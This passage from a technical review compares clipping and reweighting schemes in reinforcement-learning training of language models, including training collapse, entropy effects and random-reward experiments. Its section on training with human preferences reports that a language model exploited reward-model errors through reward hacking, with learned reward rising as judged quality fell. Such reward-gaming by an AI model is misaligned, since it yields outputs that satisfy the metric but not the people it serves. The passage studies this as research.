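Karaman and colleagues then improved on this by changing only the weights in good responses, keeping them between 0.8 and 11 instead of between 0 and 101. The 14B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 55.4% to 61.0%. Neither setting drops any tokens, so the 5.6-point gain came entirely from reweighting. It is slightly larger than the 5.2-point gap between CISPO and DAPO.

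ASPO's results also suggest that the weights affect training. Wang and colleagues trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. ASPO averaged 59.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.5% for DAPO, and 31.0% on programming, compared with 26.8%. Both methods use the same rule to drop tokens, but ASPO inverts the weights. In an earlier experiment with 12 updates per batch, the researchers had kept the mask and set every weight to 1. Peak accuracy changed by only about 0.4 points, which they attribute to chance, and they concluded that the mask matters but the weights hardly do. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a gain of almost 6 points in mathematics from inverting the weights. They also tested only one size of model.

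Another remedy is to adjust the limits. Yang and colleagues replaced GRPO's fixed clip range with a dynamic one, and this change alone outperformed GRPO, DAPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### Faster learning or a higher ceiling

When CISPO matches DAPO in half the steps, it may be getting to the same place sooner, or it may be heading somewhere better. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) separates these possibilities by fitting a curve to each run. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives it, the curve is

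R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the score at the start, and C_mid is the amount of computation at which the run has made half its total gain. B controls how steeply the score rises. A here is the ceiling that the score approaches, not the advantage. Since the curve depends on C only through C_mid/C, halving C_mid lets a run reach each score with half the computation but doesn't change the ceiling. MiniMax's result is therefore compatible with no lasting benefit.

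The scaling study, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, found a lasting benefit. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was marginally better than GSPO late in training. It is also the most independent of these comparisons, because its authors chose among losses that other groups had proposed.

GSPO's good result doesn't fit well with the idea that dropped tokens explain DAPO's lower ceiling. GSPO drops far more tokens than GRPO, so it should have done worst if lost tokens were the main problem. Neither CISPO nor GSPO removes a token because of that token's own ratio. This suggests that the damage comes more from which tokens the clip selects, or from how the loss weights the rest, than from how many tokens it drops.

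The same study found that fixing numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 without changing any limit. In other experiments, part of what looks like a fault in the clip could be numerical error in the probabilities it compares.

### Lifting the clip only for rare tokens

All the comparisons so far either change the treatment of common and rare tokens together or also change the weights. Qi and colleagues ran a narrower experiment. Their baseline was the GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base from their audit of clipped tokens, with limits at 1.28 and 0.8. They removed both limits only for tokens whose probability at sampling was below a threshold.

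With the threshold at 0.1, the training reward rose substantially faster than in the baseline. This is good evidence that clipping rare tokens slows the rise in reward, since the loss, the data and the treatment of common tokens stayed the same.

They next asked which limit was responsible. Keeping the threshold at 0.1, they lifted only the upper limit, only the lower limit, or both.

- **Upper limit only.** Rare tokens in good responses could keep rising. Entropy stayed high, but the model learned little faster than the baseline.
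- **Lower limit only.** Rare tokens in bad responses could keep falling. The model learned much faster at first, but its reward later dropped. Qi and colleagues attribute the drop to a collapse in entropy.
- **Both limits.** Learning was fast and stayed stable, and this version did best.

The usual account of clipping predicts a different result. *DAPO* and *MiniMax-M1* both argue that clipping does its harm in good responses, where the upper limit restricts how much the probability of rare words such as "Wait" can rise, and so limits exploration. If so, lifting the upper limit should have brought most of the benefit. It did preserve variety, as predicted, but that alone raised the reward only a little.

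The early speed came from learning from bad responses. Suppose the model starts a calculation in a particular wrong way 5% of the time. If the lower limit were an exact cap, each batch could reduce that probability by at most a fifth, so getting it down to 0.5% would take 11 batches in which the model made the mistake. A mistake with a 5% probability appears in a group of eight responses about a third of the time, but one with a 1% probability appears only 8% of the time. Mistakes therefore take longer to remove as they become rarer. Su and colleagues make the same argument for GPPO, that a model under the lower clip must keep sampling similar bad responses before it corrects them. Without the limit, every update on a batch can further reduce the mistake's probability.

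The later drop also has a plausible mechanism. If the other tokens' raw scores don't change, they gain a rare token's lost probability in proportion to their current probabilities. When a token falls from 0.05 to 0.01, an alternative at 0.90 gains 0.038 of the lost 0.04. Repeated at many positions, this concentrates the policy on its most likely continuations. Its responses to a prompt become more alike, and when all of them get the same reward, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from.

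Raising the upper limit as well counteracts this, because it lets rare tokens become more likely when they turn out to be useful. On this reading, exploration tokens matter mainly because they keep the model's outputs varied enough for it to continue learning from its mistakes. An estimate of the clip's harm that counted only the lost instances of "Wait" in good responses would leave out the bad responses, where learning sped up.

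The pattern also fits other groups' results. Clip-Higher loosens only the upper side and added 2 points in *DAPO*'s ablation. CISPO and GPPO restore the gradient on both sides, and they did better than Clip-Higher in their developers' tests. These methods differ in other ways, so the fit is suggestive at best.

The experiment may understate the benefit of lifting the upper limit. The baseline's upper limit was already 1.28, while its lower limit was the usual 0.8, so "upper limit only" measures the gain left after Clip-Higher. A baseline at 1.2 might have shown a larger effect. The two changes also add gradients of very different sizes. A token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.04 returns with a weight of 4, while one that has fallen from 0.01 to 0.005 returns with a weight of 0.5. Lifting the upper limit therefore adds noise along with the tokens, which could hide some of their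 value. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because lifting both limits adds the same large weights and worked best. Applying GPPO's fixed weight of 1.28 to the upper side alone would be a cleaner test.

It is also unclear what the model was unlearning so quickly. If the lower clip mainly dropped formatting and useless code here, as it did in the audit in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, some of the early speed may come from the base model learning to stop writing badly formatted answers, which is useful but has little to do with reasoning. The comparison of the two limits covers one small model on mathematics and reports its reward during training, so it can't distinguish better formatting from better reasoning.

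### Limiting the probability that moves

DPPO turns this result into a general rule. Qi and colleagues compared it with GRPO using Clip-Higher and with CISPO, capped at 5, in five configurations. Four used 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, and one used Qwen3-8B-Base. All trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with four or eight updates per batch. DPPO learned faster than Clip-Higher and finished with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 in every configuration. It did so even when only the baselines used router replay, which makes the training engine use the same experts as the inference engine. CISPO was less stable than Clip-Higher in some of these runs, in contrast to its results in the scaling study.

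The case for DPPO is that PPO's clip is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones. The settings suggest that the strictness with rare tokens matters more. PPO's lower clip removes a token's gradient once the token has lost a fifth of its old probability, a drop of at most 0.2. In four of the five configurations, DPPO's threshold was a change of 0.2 in probability, so it was never stricter than the lower clip, and it was stricter than the upper clip only for tokens that started between about 0.74 and 0.80. Qi and colleagues give a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 as an example of a dangerous change, but DPPO would keep the token's gradient at this threshold because the fall is only 0.19.

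Another version of DPPO, which limits KL divergence to 0.05, does restrain common tokens, stopping that fall at about 0.92. It also beat the baselines. But in a separate test on the 30B base model, thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on moved probability performed about equally well, even though 0.10 restrains common tokens considerably more than 0.20. If restraining common tokens more tightly caused the gain, these settings should have performed differently. The gain more likely comes from letting rare tokens move further, which all three thresholds do. Even at the strictest threshold, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.11, compared with 0.0127 under the Clip-Higher baseline.

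Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but this brought no significant gain over tracking the sampled token alone. DPPO also mostly did better than the ordinary ratio clip in smaller tests on a Llama-family model, on abstract puzzles and on Sudoku, so the benefit isn't confined to Qwen models or to mathematics.

### Training on human preferences

There is much less evidence from RLHF. Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO by training Gemma-2-9B-It on UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts and rated responses, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about which replies are more helpful or less harmful. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored the responses in both comparisons, and DPPO's scores rose faster and ended higher both times.

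A higher reward means more correct answers in mathematics, but in RLHF it may only mean that the model is exploiting the reward model's errors. An algorithm that raises the reward faster may start exploiting those errors sooner.

Another run shows both the benefit and the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judge compares each response with one from a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

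| Model | Learned reward at step 150 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not given | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 80.9% | 79.9% |

At step 150, DPPO also had an advantage under a judge not used in training, though it was under 4 points after correcting for length. DPPO kept its lead in learned reward after that, and its reward had risen from 51.3 to 70.3 by step 450, but the later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one at step 150. Qi and colleagues call this reward hacking and chose the step-150 checkpoint because of it.

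Comparing the two algorithms at the same step also makes it hard to say what the looser limit changed. GRPO's reward at step 450 was 45.2, below DPPO's at step 150, so GRPO may not have trained long enough to reach the same quality or the same errors. A comparison at equal reward would show whether DPPO produces better responses or only reaches similar ones faster. Neither the reward curves nor AlpacaEval measures how the models respond to harmful requests, although harmlessness is part of what people judged in HH-RLHF.

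## What goes wrong when the ratio clip is removed?

If looser limits often let a model learn faster, a trainer might remove the clip altogether. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this was fine for RLHF. They trained Llama-7B with PPO on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, with and without the clip, and the two reward curves were about the same. If anything, removing the clip and then the ratio itself slightly improved the results.

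Ahmadian and colleagues argued that the clip had little effect because the policy changed slowly from one update to the next. The robots first trained with PPO started from random behaviour, whereas a language model starts RLHF with most of its probability on a few likely next tokens. After the first token of a response, their fine-tuned Llama put about 60% of its probability on a single token and over 90% on the top 16. They argued that destructively large updates are much less likely from such a starting point.

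These runs made two updates per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with a KL penalty of 0.10 to keep the policy near its starting point. They were also short, at most about 110 batches each, since each batch had 2,048 responses and training made two passes over at most 112,000 prompts. The ablation reports the reward during training, so it can't show whether the clip affected response quality in ways the reward model didn't measure.

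### Separating the limit from the weight

A similar ablation on a checkable task had the opposite result. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle where the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. It used the same learning rate and number of updates per batch as the RLHF runs, but no KL penalty.

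In PPO and GRPO, the ratio both weights each token's gradient and triggers the clip. The researchers removed these functions separately and together.

- **Weight removed, clip kept.** Every surviving token got a weight of 1. Training stayed stable and the reward rose only slightly less.
- **Clip removed, weight kept.** Training became unstable within 300 steps.
- **Both removed.** Training collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps in both runs, unless the researchers added a strong KL penalty.

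Removing the weight didn't destabilise DAPO or GSPO either. This makes sense, because most of the weights left after clipping are probably close to 1 already. Replacing them with 1 adds bias, but the clipped gradient was already biased.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports the same pattern with much older data. Yao, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one setting, the trainer made 20 updates before it refreshed the model that generated responses. In another, it trained on responses that were 10 batches old. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference as long as the clip stayed in place, but training collapsed when both were removed.

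Yao and colleagues also widened the limits on the ratio to 0.4 and 3, and training stayed stable in both settings. The stabilising effect therefore doesn't depend on a limit near 0.2. However, they found a trade-off between speed and stability in a stress test that trained only on responses from the initial model.

One exception in the Countdown runs suggests that the need for a clip depends on the size of the updates. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 with the clip and 0.73 without it. According to the researchers, dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages in groups where nearly all responses get the same reward, so GRPO makes larger updates and needs the clip more.

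The arithmetic gives this explanation only modest support. Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The correct response's advantage is 0.875 under Dr. GRPO and about 2.65 under GRPO, roughly three times as large. With four correct responses, the advantage only doubles, from 0.5 to 1. The Adam optimiser largely cancels any factor that applies to the whole batch, so the main remaining difference is that GRPO gives the group with one correct response about 1.5 times as much relative weight as Dr. GRPO does. That may have been enough to matter on Countdown. But the unclipped runs of Yao and colleagues didn't divide by the standard deviation either, and they still collapsed.

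### Collapse with the clip in place

The same researchers then trained GRPO fully on-policy, with one update per batch. During an 800-step run, the reward improved for a while and then collapsed, and the policy drifted far from its starting point. This happened even though on-policy training is in theory the safest arrangement, because the data always come from the current policy. The clip was still in the loss, but it had no effect because each batch got only one update. A run with 16 updates per batch, in which the clip was active, stayed stable for 800 steps.

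A small KL penalty of 0.001 didn't help, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. The researchers didn't try a larger penalty in this setting. They repeated the on-policy run on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where GRPO also deteriorated sharply late in training.

To find the cause, they tried removing particular responses. Their own method, LGPO, discards any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. This kept on-policy training stable. In a further set of Countdown tests, they changed which responses the method discarded:

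- Discarding the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so having less data was not what helped.
- Discarding high-probability responses only when they had scored well also led to collapse. The badly scored ones had to go too.
- Discarding high-probability responses only some of the time led to collapse as well, and sooner when the method let more of them through.

The harm therefore seems to come largely from punishing responses that the model considers very likely. The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, when a token's probability is close to 1, even a small change produces a large KL divergence, and Adam can make such changes even though the raw gradients are small. Second, a bad score applies to every token in the response. If a model solves nine steps of a problem correctly and gets the tenth wrong, training also lowers the probability of the nine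 correct steps.

This filter is crude. On Countdown it removed 24.7% of training tokens, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clip, although nearly half of the tokens it removed had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing anyway. It also doesn't explain well why the ordinary clip works. A token with probability 0.99 must lose a fifth of that probability before the lower clip acts, so the clip rarely affects tokens that stay near certainty. If the clip prevents the collapse by blocking some harmful updates, those are more likely to be updates to probable tokens whose probability has already fallen a long way.

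### A small class of harmful updates

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 competition problems from MATH, all of which the model could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100% accuracy on them, so any failure to learn would be easy to see. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and the trainer made four updates per batch. They used a low-precision number format so that numerical instabilities would show up.

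DPPO, which limits how much probability moves, stayed stable and reached nearly perfect reward. The methods without a mask collapsed, whether or not they capped the importance weights. MiniRL, a PPO variant that clips the ratio but computes it from recalculated probabilities, also collapsed. The gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities kept growing before performance collapsed.

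Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. They started with the unmasked method and blocked a token's gradient only if the response had scored badly and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since it was sampled. This stabilised training, but a threshold of 0.8 did not.

Updates with a fall of more than 0.5 made up at most 0.5% of the total. Their share rose when the reward became more erratic, but that correlation alone would be weak evidence that they caused the collapse, since a failing model might produce more of them. Blocking these updates prevented the collapse, which is much stronger evidence. This result comes from one small model on one set of problems, so the threshold of 0.5 may not carry over to other runs.

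A token's probability can fall by 0.5 only if it was at least 0.5 when the model sampled the token, so these were probable tokens, unlike the rare ones that make up most of what the clip drops. For example, a token that falls from 0.95 to 0.40 has a ratio of 0.42, well below PPO's lower limit of 0.8. Any fall of 0.5 or more gives a ratio of at most 0.5, so the ordinary lower clip would block all of these updates if it used the probability at sampling as its reference.

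As noted earlier, lifting the lower clip limit for rare tokens sped up learning, but for probable tokens the same limit blocks the updates that caused the collapse here. The two effects involve different tokens, since a probability that starts below 0.1 can't fall by 0.5. That is probably why Qi and colleagues could lift both limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 without destabilising training.

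A very small share of updates can determine whether a run succeeds. You can't tell from a clip fraction of 0.5% whether the clip is preventing a collapse or discarding the rare words the model most needs to learn.

However, a ratio clip doesn't always prevent collapse, even when it uses the right reference, the probabilities at sampling. In larger runs by Qi and colleagues, GRPO with Clip-Higher used that reference and still collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. CISPO collapsed on the base version of that model.

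### Which policy the limit should be measured from

A trainer can measure how far a token's probability has moved from either the rollout policy's probability or the one the training engine recalculates. Many open-source trainers use the recalculated probability.

Qi and colleagues found that whether training stayed stable could depend on which probabilities they measured movement from. When they made a stable version of DPPO measure it from the recalculated probabilities and changed nothing else, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. Their minimal mask also stopped working after the same change.

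Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.95, but the training engine, with identical parameters, recalculates it as 0.50. After some updates, the probability is 0.42. The ratio to the recalculated value is 0.84, which is inside the usual limits, so training can lower the probability further. But the ratio to the rollout policy's value is 0.44, and the probability has fallen by 0.53 from that value, so both the lower clip and the minimal mask would block the update if they used the rollout policy as the reference.

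Some of the harmful drops in token probability may therefore come from disagreements between the two engines rather than from learning. This would help explain how a token could lose more than half its probability within a few small updates. This is an inference, because the published fraction of harmful updates doesn't separate the two causes.

There is also a theoretical reason to prefer the rollout policy. Qi and colleagues prove that

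J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

J is a policy's average reward, and L is the improvement that the trainer estimates from its samples. ξ is the largest absolute reward, and T is the maximum response length. μ is the policy that generated the data, and D is the largest total variation distance between π and μ at any position. The guarantee depends on the distance between π and μ and doesn't involve the recalculated policy.

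The formula supports the choice of reference point much better than it supports any particular threshold. With rewards up to 1 and responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the penalty stays below 1 only if D is less than about 0.00009. DPPO's threshold in the stability test was 0.15, so the theory provides no guarantee at that setting.

When a ratio clip uses the rollout policy as its reference, numerical differences alone can push a rare token's ratio past the limit, a problem DPPO mostly avoids.

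Recalculating the reference doesn't always cause collapse either. The clipped Countdown runs used a recalculated reference and remained stable, even with 16 updates per batch. But recalculation may have contributed to the on-policy collapse. With only one update per batch, it makes the ratio exactly 1, however much the engines' probabilities differ, so the clip never acts. If the ratio were measured from the rollout policy, it would differ from 1 and the clip could sometimes act. The researchers attribute the collapse to high-probability responses, not to mismatch, so this connection is a guess until somebody reruns the experiment with the rollout policy as the reference.

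### When the weight is the only restraint

CISPO and similar methods never drop a token, so only the weight limits each token's gradient. Karaman and colleagues studied the effect of changing the bounds on that weight. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with 16 updates per batch, and treated correct and incorrect responses separately.

The damage was gradual when training used only correct responses. The baseline fixed every weight at 1. When weights could rise above 1 for tokens that had become more likely, accuracy improved faster and entropy increased, but accuracy later declined as the model sampled increasingly unlikely tokens. Capping the weights at 1.28 instead of 11 delayed the decline and raised peak accuracy.

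With incorrect responses, tight bounds caused sudden collapse, in two different ways:

- **No weight above 1.** Some tokens in bad responses become more likely because of other updates. Their gradients shrink as their probability approaches 1, so they need a larger weight to push them back down. Without it, the model got stuck repeating such tokens, and its responses suddenly became much longer.
- **No weight below 1.** Tokens that had already become less likely were still pushed down at full strength. Response length fell towards zero.

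The second failure resembles the one that Qi and colleagues found, since both involve pushing down tokens whose probability has already fallen. A token that drops from 0.95 to 0.40 normally has a weight of 0.42, which reduces any further push, but a minimum weight of 1 prevents this reduction.

This may also explain why the weight mattered so much here and so little on Countdown. The clip stops training from pushing down a token in a bad response once the token has lost a fifth of its probability, so the token's weight hardly matters. When the clip is removed, only the weight softens the push. The Countdown runs that removed both the clip and the weight collapsed. The comparison is across different models and tasks, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

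Karaman and colleagues trained stably with no mask and with weights of up to 101, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse of Qi and colleagues' unmasked runs. Karaman and colleagues warn that their method might also decline with longer training, which they lacked the resources to check. They chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy for their final evaluation, so a decline near the end of a run wouldn't lower the reported scores.

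### Why the results disagree

The table compares the runs that had no clip or other mask.

| Setting | Updates per batch | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, PPO on Llama-7B | 2 | 0.10 | No harm |
| Countdown, GRPO | 2 | None | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Countdown, Dr. GRPO | 2 | None | Stable for 300 steps |
| MATH stability test | 4 | None | Collapsed |
| Mathematics, CISPO with weights up to 101 | 16 | None | Stable for the length of the run |

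The number of updates per batch can't alone explain why the results differ. The RLHF and Countdown runs both made two updates per batch and had opposite results. CISPO made 16 and did not collapse, while on-policy GRPO made only one and did. More updates give the policy more room to move away from the data, but something else must determine how far it moves.

The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ in both the RLHF and the Countdown runs, so it can't explain the difference between them. The scale of the advantages, which also affects the step size, might explain it. The comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO is direct evidence for this because the two differ only in the division by the standard deviation, but it covers one task and 300 steps.

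The KL penalty is probably the most important difference between the RLHF and Countdown results. A strong KL penalty stabilised Countdown training without a ratio or a clip, and the RLHF runs had a penalty throughout. The penalty may have protected the RLHF runs, but that is still an inference. The coefficients aren't directly comparable, because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards, and Ahmadian and colleagues don't report the same ablation with the penalty removed.

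Qi and colleagues measured the mismatch between engines and saw it grow before their runs collapsed. Its role in the other experiments is an inference. The RLHF models trained with a context of 512 tokens, while the stability test used 8,000, so the two engines had fewer positions at which they could disagree. Countdown solutions are probably short too, which could explain why the clipped runs tolerated the recalculated reference.

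The RLHF ablation may have ended before any problem appeared. It lasted roughly 110 batches, while on Countdown the runs without a ratio or a clip took 120 to 180 steps to collapse, and on-policy GRPO took much longer. However, the policy moved slowly in the RLHF runs, with no sign that a problem was coming. The same doubt applies to Dr. GRPO, since on-policy GRPO would also have completed a 300-step test without collapsing.

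## Does the clip favour what the model already does?

The ratio clip can prevent a collapse, but it may also bias a stable run. Some researchers argue that it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, because the upper clip leaves rare tokens less room to rise in probability than common ones. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics.

Ordinary rewards make this hard to test. A model that settles on a few kinds of response may do so because of the clip, or because those responses earn high rewards. Several groups have therefore trained models on rewards that carry no information.

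### Why random rewards isolate the clip

In the usual setup, a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0. If eight of 16 responses to a prompt earn 1, GRPO gives those eight an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards* that when a model is usually right, most of the penalised responses are correct, as are most of the rewarded ones. Rewarding mostly correct responses therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will improve.

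Without a clip, the flips cancel out on average, because a token with ratio r contributes r ∇ log π after a win and −r ∇ log π after a loss. Once r leaves the permitted interval, the clip removes one of these two contributions. The table gives the multiplier on ∇ log π when ε is 0.2.

| Ratio | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.7 | 0 | +0.35 |
| 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
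| 1.3 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.65 |

The clip thus turns pure noise into a pull towards the token's old probability. Shao and colleagues derive the general form of this effect, which they call clipping bias. The calculation assumes that a token's ratio doesn't depend on its own coin flip. This is reasonable if the trainer uses each response for only one update, as in their runs, which split 1,024 responses into eight mini-batches.

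Shao and colleagues attribute the clip's bias towards likely tokens to its upper limit. A rare token reaches that limit after a tiny rise in probability, but a very common one can never reach it, so noise can raise the common token's probability freely while the clip restrains the rare one's. The pull towards the old probability would not by itself create this bias.

The lower clip has the opposite effect, because it pulls the rare token back up when its probability falls too far. The policy becomes more concentrated if the upper clip's pull is stronger, and the arithmetic suggests that it is. With evenly split rewards, the upper clip's average multiplier is at least 0.6, while the lower clip's is at most 0.4. A rare token also needs a slightly smaller change in its logit to reach the upper limit than the lower one.

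Random rewards don't isolate the clip's effect perfectly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that updates that average zero can still change a model's average behaviour, because equal steps in opposite directions can have unequal effects. Suppose a position has two possible tokens, with probabilities of 95% and 5% and an entropy of 0.199. Raising the likelier token's logit by 1 reduces the entropy to 0.094, and lowering it by 1 increases the entropy to 0.377. These average 0.236, so the noise alone raises the expected entropy.

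Chen and colleagues calculated that, with two tokens and no clip, random updates raise entropy on average if the more likely token has more than about 82% of the probability, and lower it otherwise. A clipped run on random rewards therefore needs an unclipped run for comparison.

### How each limit changes entropy

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, splits the change in entropy after an update into three parts: the effect that the rewards would have had without a clip, the effect of the lower clip, and the effect of the upper clip. With random rewards, the first part is zero if one ignores terms in the square of the learning rate. For a simplified form of the update, this leaves

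ΔH ≈ c [ p₁ (S₁ − H) − p₂ (S₂ − H) ]

H is the entropy at one position in a response, which is the average surprise (−log π) of the tokens there. A token drawn from the current policy has probability p₁ of being below the lower limit and p₂ of being above the upper one. S₁ and S₂ are the average surprise of the tokens in those two groups. The positive constant c combines the learning rate, the size of the advantages and how often the model reaches the position.

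The lower clip raises entropy if the tokens below its limit are more surprising than average, and the upper clip lowers entropy if the same is true of the tokens above its limit. Both conditions usually hold in a language model, because most positions have one dominant token, and the tokens outside the limits are the rare alternatives. If the dominant token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, its ratio hardly changes, but the probability left for the alternatives doubles. If they share it in the same proportions as before, each has a ratio of 2. If the dominant token's probability instead rises to 0.995, their ratios fall to 0.5.

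The result depends on this shape. When Park and colleagues used random rewards to train a model with freshly initialised weights, whose probabilities were close to uniform, the clip did not bias entropy up or down.

Their proof requires one token to have nearly all the probability, roughly 98.7% or more for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, like Qwen's, and a small learning rate. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school word problems, 63% of positions had a token with at least 99% of the probability at the start, and 86% did after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions but leaves out many of the uncertain ones, where the ratio clip drops the most tokens. It also treats each position's probabilities as separate parameters, whereas a real model shares its parameters across all positions.

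### Entropy in real training runs

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on random rewards with different clipping limits. Tightening the upper limit lowered entropy, and tightening the lower limit raised it. With both limits at the usual 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy fell. Entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards.

A second test compared single updates on Qwen2.5-3B, using true rewards and the AdamW optimiser. After one shared update, the researchers copied the model, the optimiser's state and the batch, then ran the next update in four ways: with no clip, with each of the two clips alone, and with both. Only the clipping differed, so it must have caused any difference in entropy.

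| Clip switched on | Change in entropy, other clip off | Change in entropy, other clip on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.00054 | +0.00064 |
| Upper | −0.00157 | −0.00148 |

The directions of the effects match the theory, and the upper clip's effect is two to three times as large as the lower clip's. The absolute changes are tiny, but they come from a single update, and a training run includes hundreds of updates.

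With true rewards, the clip is only one influence on entropy. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with the upper clip off and the lower clip on. This raised entropy under random rewards, but entropy still fell under true rewards because learning to avoid wrong answers also concentrates the policy. Removing the upper clip slows the fall in entropy but may not stop it.

To see whether the lost variety matters, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one limit removed at a time and sampled 32 answers to each problem. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests and three training runs.

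| Limits | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

Without the upper clip, the model could solve more problems given enough tries, but a typical answer was no more accurate. The 5-point gain is modest beside a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between runs, and it came mainly from the hardest tests, with AIME 2024 rising from 26.3% to 38.2%. This fits an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which lifting only the upper limit for rare tokens kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. The result is also direct evidence that the clip narrows the range of solutions a model produces, the effect Clip-Higher was meant to counteract.

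### Accuracy gains from random rewards

The dispute is about a stronger claim, that this narrowing can make a model more accurate. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that coin-flip rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding a random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses also produced gains of 15 to 20 points, although at different speeds.

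Before training, this model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Shao and colleagues argue that the clip amplified what the model already did most often, and that accuracy rose because writing code happened to work well.

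This would also explain why random rewards rarely helped other models. Llama models and OLMo2-7B wrote no code, so they had no coding habit to amplify. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

There is good evidence that writing code helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo models. This evidence doesn't involve the clip.

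To test the clip itself, they removed its effect in three ways. They switched it off in the loss, enlarged the mini-batch, or shrank the batch of responses. The last two changes left each batch with only one update, so every ratio was 1. With the clip, the average probability of the model's sampled tokens, its use of code and its accuracy all rose. Without it, token probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve on average.

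The three ways of removing the clip have different weaknesses. The runs with one update per batch were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have learned less. The runs with the clip switched off made the full number of updates, but their results varied widely with the random seed. Some of them still reached high accuracy, so the clip can't be necessary for the gain, though it may make the gain more reliable.

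In the first version of their paper, in June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping bias as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the abstract of the February 2026 revision, they offer clipping bias as the explanation.

### Gains without the clip

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, learning rate and clip range, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without the clip and sometimes declined with it. They conclude that the clip supplies no useful learning signal.

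They support this by reporting that the clip fraction never exceeded 0.2% of tokens and estimating that the clip barely changes the objective. Their entropy measurements weaken that argument. Entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones, so clipping about one token in a thousand was enough to determine whether entropy rose or fell. A small clip fraction can't rule out an effect on accuracy either.

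The gains without the clip are stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues also trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on random rewards with no clip. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its performance dropped sharply. The same model also improved with the clip on. The gain here didn't depend on the clip, which seems to have mattered for keeping the run stable.

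Lower entropy doesn't explain the gains either, since accuracy rose both in some runs where entropy fell and in some where entropy rose. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the clip on past AIME problems, which are harder, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Concentrating a policy on its likely answers should help only if those answers tend to be right.

The two groups' results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that unclipped runs can improve, but they disagree about how often. Results vary so much between seeds that a handful of runs could easily support either conclusion. The groups also used different training software and prompts, and this model is unusually sensitive to its prompt.

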